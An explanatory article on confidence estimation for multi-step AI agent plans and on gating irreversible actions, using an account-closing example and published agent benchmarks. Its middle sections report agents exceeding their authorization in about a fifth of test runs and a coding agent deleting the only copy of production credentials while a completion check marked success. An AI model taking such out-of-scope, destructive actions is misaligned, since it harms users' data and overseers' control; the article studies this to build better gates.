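# Confidence estimates for multi-step AI agent plans and the gating of irreversible actions

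## Agent plans, irreversible actions and measures of confidence

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling outside software and reading the results. Companies use agents to edit code, book travel, answer customers and move money. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record, cannot be undone. Developers therefore place a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate is a rule or program that lets a proposed action run, holds it for a person's approval or refuses it.

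A gate can use confidence estimates, which are probabilities that an action is right or that a task will succeed. Uncertainty quantification, the field that produces these estimates, has worked mostly on single questions with single answers. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need a different treatment because they act on external systems and gather new information from users and databases as they go.

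### Closing an account in six steps

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to close an account, and the shop's agent sets out to do the following.

| Step | Action | What changes outside the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify the customer's identity | Nothing | Only reads |
| 2 | Read the account balance | Nothing | Only reads |
| 3 | Refund the balance | Money moves to the customer | Compensable |
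| 4 | Export the records | A new file appears in the shop's storage | Reads the records; deleting the file undoes the rest |
| 5 | Delete the account | The account and its data disappear | Final |
| 6 | Email a confirmation | The customer receives a message | Final |

This list is the agent's plan, the steps it intends to take, in order. Each step here needs one tool call, which is a request to outside software with its arguments. The refund call, for example, carries an account number, an amount and a destination card. The trajectory is the record of what happened in one run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action and each o is the observation returned. The trajectory can differ from the plan. If the refund times out and the agent tries again, a six-step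 plan produces a trajectory of seven actions.

The status column follows *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that can be exactly reversed, those whose effects can be acceptably offset, and those whose effects are impossible or impractical to offset. It also separates the agent's own context from the state of the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but doing so does not restore a deleted account.

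Some of these labels depend on circumstances. Step 5 is final only if the shop has no backup it can restore. Step 4 would become final if the file went to an outside party, because the shop cannot take back information that someone has already read. The refund is compensable because the shop can ask for the money back or write off a known sum. However, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) caution in *Can You Undo It?* that the existence of a refund operation does not show that all the consequences are bounded.

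Irreversible steps appear to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its public interface and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. This figure doesn't measure how many tasks include an irreversible call. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the sampling gave extra weight to deployments that make many calls in a row. In the account-closing plan, two of the six calls are irreversible.

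### What a gate has to settle

Before step 5 runs, the shop needs to know whether the step is right, whether the whole task will succeed, and whether anyone could undo a mistake. One answer can be a reason to run a tool call while another is a reason not to run it.

Step confidence is the estimated probability that one step is right. Plan confidence is the estimated probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything seen so far. Suppose the export in step 4 wrote an empty file but returned a success code. The deletion call names the correct customer and account, so it is right as a step, but running it destroys records the shop meant to keep. High step confidence would be justified here, but high plan confidence would not. A task can also succeed after a step fails, as when the agent looks up the wrong account in step 2, finds that the name doesn't match, and corrects the error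 with a second lookup. As Lin and colleagues point out, someone has to choose what counts as success for a step, and that choice determines what step confidence measures.

Neither probability measures whether a mistake is recoverable. If the balance lookup and the deletion each have a calibrated step confidence of 0.97, about three in a hundred of each will go wrong. The failed lookups can be repeated, but the wrongly deleted accounts are lost. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility separately from both model confidence and severity. They separate it from severity because an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime.

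A fourth question is whether the agent has permission to act. If a customer writes only to ask how account closure works, the agent could be able to complete all six steps, with a well-founded plan confidence of 0.99, and still have no authority to delete anything.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authorization in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Each of their 286 tasks has one list of criteria for completion and another of actions outside the user's instruction, and they judged every run against both. They left the forbidden actions technically possible because being able to delete files, for example, does not mean having permission to delete them. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at the low setting, 19.1% at the high one). These rates are not estimates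 for everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around known cases of overstepping and exposed the agents to pressures in that direction.

In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a tidy-up of a directory of five files, one of which holds the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted every file, and the automatic check for task completion recorded a success. If a developer fits a plan-confidence score to labels like that one, destructive runs like this will score high. In matched scenarios, removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to touch raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. This suggests that the agent had been following the written boundary and was much less reliable at inferring one.

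A developer could count unauthorized actions as failures when labelling past runs. The score would then reflect them, but it would still be a forecast rather than permission. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, requires a model to keep to the agreed scope even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. The October 2026 revision, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also distinguishes predicting what a user would eventually decide from having the user's decision. A 95% chance that the customer would agree to the deletion therefore gives the agent good reason to ask the customer before deleting anything.

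### Where the uncertainty comes from

Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguity or noise aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. If a customer with two accounts writes "close my account", the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask which one. If the agent doesn't know the shop's refund rule, it should look the rule up or hand the case to someone who knows it. Tools and environments add further uncertainty. For example, a balance lookup can return a stale figure, which a second query might reveal but examining the model would not.

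A single score mixes all of these. It may also indicate doubt where there is no problem, because high uncertainty about a step can simply mean that several actions are valid, as Oh and colleagues note. The agent could reasonably export the records before or after the refund, so a probability split evenly between the two orders is no sign of error. Uncertainty can also fall as well as grow along a trajectory. Reading the balance removes a doubt that existed before step 2, so plan confidence should change as observations arrive.

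### Calibration and discrimination on ten predictions

A confidence score needs two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so a fraction p of all cases with confidence p succeed. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures.

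The table below gives invented figures for ten runs of the account-closing agent. Each confidence is a plan confidence taken just before step 5. They are all taken at the same point because Lin and colleagues define calibration for trajectories separately at each checkpoint. If checkpoints were pooled, overconfidence late in a run could cancel out underconfidence early on.

| Run | Plan confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
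|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.92 | 1 | 0.0064 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| E | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| F | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 |
| G | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| H | 0.60 | 0 | 0.3600 |
| I | 0.40 | 1 | 0.3600 |
| J | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |

Mean confidence is 0.74 and the success rate is 0.60. The signed gap, mean confidence minus success rate, is +0.14, so the score is overconfident on average.

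**Expected calibration error (ECE)** looks for gaps within ranges of confidence. It groups the predictions into bins, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages these differences in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |success rate in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Runs A to D have a mean confidence of 0.9375 and a success rate of 0.75, a gap of 0.1875. Runs E to H have 0.7375 against 0.50, a gap of 0.2375. Runs I and J have 0.35 against 0.50, a gap of 0.15 in the other direction. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.1875 + 0.4 × 0.2375 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.20. It exceeds the signed gap because underconfidence at the bottom no longer offsets overconfidence above it. The result depends heavily on the bins. One bin for all ten runs gives 0.14 and a separate bin for each run gives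 0.38, so an ECE without its binning rule, or from a very small sample, is hard to interpret.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)². It needs no bins, and lower is better. The last column of the table adds up to 2.3818, so the Brier score is 0.238. Runs D and F, which failed despite high confidence, contribute about 60% of it.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and chance gives 0.5. The six successes and four failures in the table make 24 pairs. Runs A, B and C each outrank all four failures, E outranks three, G two and I one, which totals 18, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. Halving every confidence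 in the table would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75.

**The risk–coverage curve** comes closest to describing what a gate does. Coverage is the share of cases that the gate lets through, starting with those of highest confidence, and risk is the failure rate among them.

| Runs let through | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A–C | 30% | 0% |
| A–D | 40% | 25% |
| A–E | 50% | 20% |
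| A–G | 70% | 29% |
| A–J | 100% | 40% |

A gate set at 0.91 would allow three deletions, all in successful closures, and hold the other seven, of which three would also have succeeded. Ten runs are far too few for choosing a threshold, and one chosen after the outcomes are known will tend to perform better on those runs than on new ones.

### Why calibration alone is not enough

Now replace every confidence in the table with 0.60, the overall success rate. Six runs in ten succeed, as forecast, so calibration is perfect.

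| Measure | Varied scores | Constant 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +0.14 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A gate cannot use the constant forecast to separate safe runs from unsafe ones. With a threshold of 0.60 or lower, it lets all ten deletions run, including the four in failed closures, and with any higher threshold it holds all ten. The varied scores are badly calibrated, but a gate can use them to pick out some of the safe runs.

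The standard decomposition of the Brier score explains the near-tie. Lin and colleagues describe it as a penalty for miscalibration, a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the base rate. The constant forecast has no penalty and no reward, so its score is the base-rate term, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The varied scores get a reward for separation, but the penalty for overconfidence cancels nearly all of it.

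Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough past runs, a developer can map each raw score to the success rate observed at that score. If the mapping preserves the order of the scores, they separate successes from failures as well as before. But no such mapping can separate successes from failures that have the same score. Calibration still matters when a gate weighs the harm of a wrong deletion against the harm of a delay, because that comparison requires probabilities, not just a ranking.

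All these measures count every failure equally, whether it leads to a repeated lookup or the loss of a customer's data. Lin and colleagues add that the risk–coverage curve doesn't account for the harm of stopping partway through a task. For example, if the gate holds the account closure at step 5, the customer already has the refund and the account is still open.

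## Confidence in a single tool call

A gate that applies a threshold to step confidence needs an estimate of that confidence before the call runs. Developers can base the estimate on five signals, listed here for the deletion call in step 5 of the account-closing plan.

| Signal | What goes in | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The conversation and the proposed call | Text only; one short extra request |
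| Token probabilities | The probability of each piece of text in the call | Token probabilities; almost free |
| Agreement among resampled calls | Several fresh attempts at the same step | Text only; each attempt costs another generation |
| Internal activations | The network's internal values as it reads the request or writes the call | The model's weights and some example calls; almost free once set up |
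| A second model as checker | The conversation, the call and the shop's rules | Text only; one or more requests to another model |

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* that providers of leading models tend not to disclose token probabilities. A team using such a provider's model usually has to estimate confidence by asking the model to state it, sampling the model repeatedly or using a second model.

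Stated confidence is the simplest of these methods. The developer shows the model its proposed call and asks for the probability that the call is right. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks a true-or-false question instead and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Both depend on the model recognizing its own mistake. Stated numbers can also be coarse. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports so many tied scores that changing the threshold sometimes made no difference.

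### Token probabilities in a deletion call

A language model writes a tool call as a series of tokens (short pieces of text) and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. Suppose a customer has two accounts, 4471 and 4417, and asks to close 4471. The agent writes `delete_account(account_id="4471", reason="customer request")`. The figures below are invented, and some of the pieces are longer than real tokens.

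| Piece of the call | Probability | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_account` | 0.99 | `deactivate_account` |
| `(account_id=` | 1.00 | |
| Opening quotation mark | 0.75 | A single quotation mark |
| `44` | 0.98 | Another number |
| `71` | 0.80 | `17` |
| `", reason="` | 1.00 | |
| `customer request` | 0.70 | `requested by customer` |
| `")` | 1.00 | |

The product of these probabilities is 0.41, the geometric mean is 0.89 and the minimum is 0.70. Ye and colleagues tested the same three summaries on a logarithmic scale, where the product becomes the sum −Σ log pᵢ.

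The product is the probability that the model writes exactly this text, not the probability that the deletion is right. Much of the doubt here is about a quotation mark and the wording of a note. Ye and colleagues therefore also tried counting only tokens that carry meaning and excluding those that the syntax dictates. Leaving out the quotation mark raises the product to 0.54. A developer who knows that nobody acts on the reason field could leave that out too, which raises it to 0.78. Nearly all the remaining doubt is then about the two digits that identify the account to be deleted.

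Ye and colleagues tested eight open models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with reference answers for each call. Across four task types combined, the product of the token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for P(True). Counting only meaningful tokens raised the AUROC to 0.78, which was not a statistically significant gain, but it reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. The geometric mean of the token probabilities was badly overconfident, because a call contains many near-certain tokens that pull the average up.

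On the task that required several calls and a choice among functions, holding back the least certain 30% of cases raised accuracy among the rest from 79% to 86%. That gain is useful for searches and lookups, but one error in seven is still far too many for deletions.

A high probability on the tool's name is especially easy to misread, because a name can be predictable without being the right choice. *SPORK* (2026) describes a system that guesses an agent's next tool so that the tool can start sooner. It acts only when every token in the name has a probability of at least 0.90, a rule that filtered out 77% of guesses while keeping every correct one. However, when *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the probability of the written name to detect wrong calls, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67 on four models.

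### When two calls are the same action

Resampling means asking the model to write the same step again several times, with some randomness, and measuring how far the attempts agree. The developer has to decide what counts as agreement. Suppose ten attempts at the deletion call come out as follows:

- Four match the original exactly.
- Two use single quotation marks.
- Two give the reason as "requested by customer".
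- Two name account 4417.

| Rule for "same action" | Group sizes | Agreement with the original | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Identical after parsing | 6, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Same effect on the account | 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how widely the attempts spread across groups, where pₖ is the share in group k. It is zero when all attempts agree. Parsing turns each call into a syntax tree, which removes differences in quotation marks and, in the version Ye and colleagues used, in the order of arguments. The last rule requires knowing that in this shop the reason is only a note, while the account number determines whose data the call deletes. A general measure of text similarity would rate the calls for 4471 and 4417 as almost identical and penalize the harmless rewording of the reason.

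The text of two tool calls is not always enough to determine whether they will have the same effect. Lin and colleagues observe that two different database queries may return the same result, while identical calls may produce different results once the environment has changed. For example, repeating a refund call could send the money a second time.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, grouping parsed calls raised the AUROC of the entropy score from 0.72 to 0.74, still no better than the plain product of token probabilities. Resampling works less well here than in ordinary question answering because function names and formats leave the model little freedom. The average token probability was 0.97 for tool calls and 0.71 for a set of factual questions, and ten attempts formed an average of 3.4 groups for tool calls and 6.4 for the questions. In one failure, a model added an unwanted `year=1882` to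 a call, and every new attempt repeated the mistake, so the entropy score did not reveal it. Similarly, if the shop's agent had misread the account number in step 2, all ten attempts could name the same wrong account, and the entropy would be zero.

### Reading the model's activations

Wu and colleagues try to predict a wrong tool choice before the model has written anything. They compute one vector per tool by averaging the model's activations over two or three example requests, then compare each new request with all of these vectors. A wrong choice is more likely when the two closest tools are nearly tied. The gap between them predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, and the check added less than a tenth of a millisecond. The test included only 13 to 61 errors per model, too few for them to set a threshold. The method also covers only the choice of tool, so it cannot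 catch a wrong account number. It also has difficulty with near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors were almost parallel.

A classifier can cover the arguments as well. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a call matched a reference, using final-layer activations at the function name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. On GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier was 86% accurate but caught only 53% of the bad calls. Flagging nothing would have been 76% accurate, because 76% of the calls were good. On Qwen-7B, the classifier was 74% accurate, below the 83% from flagging nothing, and two-thirds of its alarms were false. Checking agreement across three attempts did better on GPT-OSS-20B, catching 79% of bad calls with no false alarms.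 The tasks were mostly calculations with one right answer, which suits checking agreement.

Each new model needs its own classifier, and each new kind of task may need one too. Lin and colleagues found no study that tested whether a classifier trained on factual questions can predict the correctness of actions in long tool-using runs.

Scoring proposed calls also cannot reveal a call that the agent should have made but didn't, such as an export. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) examines activations just before each action for signs of missed or unnecessary calls.

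### A second model as checker

A checker can apply rules that the agent has overlooked. *CAST* (2026) divides the tests among several models, which look for unsupported arguments, violations of the domain's rules and the wrong choice of tool. An action must pass all three tests. For the account deletion, these tests could catch a number that appears nowhere in the conversation, a deletion during a mandatory waiting period, and a deletion when the customer wanted a temporary suspension.

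The quality of such checks varies with the task. In *E-valuator* (2025), a judge model received the original problem and the agent's tool calls with their arguments. It had an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.021 on medical questions, compared with 0.60 and 0.053 on school mathematics.

More information should help a checker, but some of it exists only after the call. For coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares a checker that receives only the text of each candidate action with one that also receives the tool output. A developer can produce that output safely by running each candidate on a copy of the code. The shop would need an accurate copy of its customer database to do the same for an account deletion.

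### Do single-answer methods work for agents?

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether confidence methods designed for single answers can detect failed agent runs. They tested GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 on 200 multi-turn problems from BFCL-v4 and on the retail (114), airline (50) and telecom (114) tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. For each task, they recorded one run without random sampling and three with it, then measured how well each score predicted whether the first run succeeded.

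| Family of scores | Extra runs | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment (stated confidence or P(True)) | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on the types of action taken | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the outcome, as judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The means use each family's best score for every combination of model and dataset, which favors families with many variants. Token probabilities had at least a dozen variants and still ranked second to last. The order of the top three is uncertain because the typical 95% interval for a single result was about ±0.10.

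One adaptation that helped was rerunning the whole task instead of a single step. When Bouchard and Chauhan held the conversation fixed on the airline tasks and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action, the AUROC never exceeded 0.588. Another was comparing the agent's actions instead of its closing messages. Their action-set score divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run of the account closure uses all six actions and another omits the export, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. But this score ignores arguments, so a rerun that deleted the wrong account would still score 1. The judge model avoids that problem by comparing outcomes.

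No family of methods was reliable in every setting. On the airline tasks, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.225 to 0.659 depending on the model. The outcome judge's AUROC fell to 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom, where only 11% of runs succeeded and the judge was mostly comparing failures with each other. The results for token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across turns, which the next section covers.

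These results support self-assessment as a starting point that takes little compute, but they don't show that it would stop a bad deletion, because Bouchard and Chauhan scored completed runs and did not test interventions. Full reruns need a simulated environment, since repeating the account closure on the live system would repeat its refund and deletion.

### Whether to call a tool and whether the answer is right

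An agent may be right that it needs a tool and wrong about the answer it produces with it. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for the two judgments:

Pr(call warranted | c_call = c) = c

Pr(answer correct | c_answer = c) = c

They cite *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that these can be miscalibrated in different directions. However, Xuan and colleagues measured only confidence in the final answer, and the contrast they found is between types of tool.

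The model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered questions without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and with tools it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The table gives its mean stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
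| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to faulty code often producing an error message, whereas a search returns something even when nothing relevant exists. Even with code, the model still gave its wrong answers a confidence of nearly 0.9. The distinction between the two types of tool is also not clear-cut, since Xuan and colleagues group API queries with search and SQL with code, but a shop could fetch the same balance with either an API query or SQL.

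Training reduced the overconfidence. A simple reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. An answer with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so the model can avoid any penalty by answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Training with this reward greatly improved calibration, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that every correct answer earned at least 1 and no wrong answer earned more than 0. Accuracy rose to 45.5%, and the ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303. They tested models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mostly short answers, so the results may not hold for larger agents.

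*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests ways to decide whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct should call a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, a classifier using the model's activations reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the probability that the first token would begin a tool call. A good score shows that a balance lookup is worth making, but it is little evidence that a refund made afterward will be correct.

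### Errors in what a tool returns

Suppose the balance lookup in step 2 returns an old figure of $40 from the shop's database when the account holds $90. The agent refunds $40 and prepares to delete the account with $50 still in it. The token probabilities for the refund can all be near 1, because $40 is the obvious amount given the text the model has read. Resampled attempts agree because they all start with the same $40 in the conversation. The activations reflect the same text, and a second model that reads only the transcript has no other figure to compare it with. None of these signals measures whether the database figure is correct.

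In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) suggests lowering an agent's confidence when a tool's response differs from what the agent expected. The earlier confidence is multiplied by γ = exp(−CE), where CE is the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual type of response. When the response has a single actual type, γ equals the probability the agent assigned to that type. If the agent expected success with probability 0.95 and received an error, γ would be 0.05. But the old balance arrives in a successful response, so γ would be 0.95 and the agent's confidence would barely fall.

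Another approach is to add the tool's own uncertainty. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, approximate the total as

H(answer | question) ≈ H(answer | tool output, question) + H(tool output | call)

where H is entropy. This works when the tool reports probabilities. A fraud classifier that is 90% sure a request is genuine, for example, contributes 0.33. Their method assumes that the tool's entropy is known, and few business systems report one. Entropy also measures spread, not error, so a lookup that always returns the same outdated balance would contribute zero.

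*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematical tasks fell both when a model accepted tool results too readily and when it ignored them.

A developer can instead check directly whether a tool call had its intended effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs each tool action with a read-only test that returns true, false or unknown. After the export in step 4, such a test could open the file and count the records, which would catch an empty file even if the export had returned a success code. The test's reliability depends on how it defines success, since a simple count would accept a file full of blank records. The test must also run before the deletion in step 5, while the loss can still be prevented.

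## From step confidence to plan confidence

Before it deletes the account in step 5, the shop needs the probability that the whole closure will succeed. A developer who has a confidence for every step can simply multiply them:

plan confidence ≈ c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T

Here c_t is the confidence in step t and T is the number of steps. Under this product rule, small chances of error add up quickly in a long plan.

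| Confidence in each step | 6 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

By this rule, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about 90% of ten-step plans but only 37% of 100-step plans. To complete 90% of 50-step plans, it would have to get 99.8% of its steps right.

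Errors in step confidence also compound over a plan. Suppose the agent states 0.99 for every step, but only 97% of its steps are right. If the steps are independent, multiplying the stated confidences gives 0.94 for a six-step plan, while the true success rate is 83%. For a 50-step plan, it gives 0.61, while the true rate is 22%.

A plan's score can also be the mean, lowest or last of its step scores. The choice matters, as Bouchard and Chauhan found for token probabilities. Suppose the six steps of the account closure have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The product is 0.80, the lowest is 0.90, the mean is 0.96 and the last is 0.99. If every step has to succeed, the plan cannot be more likely to succeed than its weakest step, so neither the mean nor the last score can be the plan's probability of success. The mean also ignores length. A 60-step plan with the same mix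 of confidences still has a mean of 0.96, but its product is 0.10.

### Why calibrated steps can give a wrong product

Multiplying assumes that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. To see what happens otherwise, let Y₁ and Y₂ equal 1 when steps 1 and 2 succeed and 0 when they fail, with success probabilities p₁ and p₂. The covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ is Pr(both succeed) − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1−p)). Therefore

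Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

If each of the two steps succeeds 90% of the time and their correlation is 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The product rule's estimate of 0.81 is too low because failures tend to occur in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no failures. In the account closure, an agent that misreads the account number in step 2 will probably also refund, export and delete the wrong account, but those four errors spoil only one run.

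Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that perfectly calibrated step confidences don't solve this problem. Suppose two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the plan succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the plan never succeeds.

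In a short plan, dependence between steps has a limited effect on the probability that the whole plan succeeds. Whatever the correlations, the probability that all T steps succeed is at most the smallest step probability and at least the sum of the step probabilities minus (T − 1), or zero if that is negative. For the six confidences above, assuming they are the true success rates, the range is 0.78 to 0.90. For 50 steps at 0.99 each, the range is 0.50 to 0.99, and the product, 0.61, is only one possible value in that range.

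An exact formula does exist. By the chain rule of probability,

Pr(all succeed) = Pr(Y₁ = 1) × Pr(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) × … × Pr(Y_T = 1 | all earlier steps succeeded)

In the two-step example, the second step succeeds 90% of the time overall but 95% of the time after a successful first step, so the probability that both succeed is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The developer can still multiply, but each factor must be the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded.

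These conditional probabilities are hard to obtain. An agent's confidence depends on the transcript, which may not show an earlier error, as with the outdated balance of $40. Past runs provide less evidence about later steps, because only runs with no earlier failure can be used to estimate a step's conditional probability. If a developer has 500 runs and each step succeeds 95% of the time after a clean start, about 189 runs are still clean when they reach step 20 and about 40 when they reach step 50.

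### Errors the agent can repair

Even the exact formula gives the probability that every step succeeds, which equals the probability of completing the task only if any failed step makes the whole task fail. Agents often recover from a failed step by retrying a call or changing the plan, as when a second lookup corrects a wrong one. The product is therefore too pessimistic for plans with many repairable steps, although the assumption is accurate for a step like a deletion with no backup.

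A developer could avoid the problem by redefining success. Under what Lin and colleagues call the survival convention, a step succeeds if the task can still succeed after it. The wrong lookup then counts as a success and the wrong deletion as a failure, and the task succeeds exactly when every step does. However, labeling a step now requires knowing whether the task can still succeed, which the step alone doesn't show. That is close to what plan confidence was supposed to estimate, so the difficulty shifts to labeling the steps.

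### Overconfidence and dependence in measured runs

The product of the step confidences can be too high because the individual confidences are inflated, or too low because failures cluster. Lin and colleagues measured both effects.

Their first experiment used chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K (school math problems) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 150 chains in each of four conditions, with each chain's questions asked either in one shared conversation or in separate ones. The expected calibration error of the step confidences was between 0.16 and 0.20. Multiplying them to get a confidence for the whole chain gave an error between 0.36 and 0.53.

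Most of this overestimate came from overconfidence. Only one condition, mathematics problems in a shared conversation, had a measurable correlation between step errors. There, Lin and colleagues attribute +0.468 of the error to compounded overconfidence and +0.048 to dependence. The direction of the smaller term is unclear, because they count it toward the overestimate although their formula implies that a positive correlation should have offset part of it. Either way, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much as dependence. A model fitted to the same step confidences, with no information about dependence, removed most of the error.

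However, the design limited dependence because no question relied on the answer to another. The correlation in that condition was only 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159), and the correlations in the other three were near zero.

Dependence was stronger in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects through text commands. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps each across 134 games. Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld's expert planner to calculate how far the agent was from its goal after every step. They then measured how strongly success at a step correlated with having succeeded at every step before it. To make sure that the correlation didn't just reflect hard games, they compared repeated attempts at the same game. They repeated the measurement with Llama-3.1-8B over 416 episodes.

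| What counts as a successful step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets no further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The environment accepts the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The agent gets closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Only the interval for Llama's 0.021 includes zero. How strongly steps depend on each other therefore varies a great deal with the definition of success.

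Even weak dependence had a large effect over a long run. Under the most lenient definition, Qwen got through 20 steps without an error in 62% of cases, while the product of the actual step success rates was 49%. At 50 steps the figures were 27% and 14%. The formula that Lin and colleagues derive explains why the gap widens. The amount by which a clean record raises the chance of success at step k is

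ρ_k √(p_k(1−p_k)) √((1−R)/R)

where p_k is the overall success rate at that step, R is the probability of a clean record so far, and ρ_k is the correlation in question. The last factor is 0.33 when R is 0.9 and 2 when R is 0.2. The same correlation therefore matters six times as much late in a run, when few runs are still clean.

These products used true success rates rather than the agents' stated confidences. In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident at all 50 steps. Qwen's stated confidence was 0.23 too low over the first ten steps and 0.31 too low over the last ten. Underconfidence and dependence both pushed the product down in ALFWorld, whereas overconfidence had pushed it up in the question chains. A fixed adjustment taken from one task could therefore make the product less accurate on another.

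The product can still help rank runs. In ALFWorld, the running product of stated confidences predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama. But a forecast that used only the number of steps taken reached 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. Some of the product's ranking ability may therefore come from counting steps, since the product shrinks with every step and failing ALFWorld runs tend to continue until the step limit.

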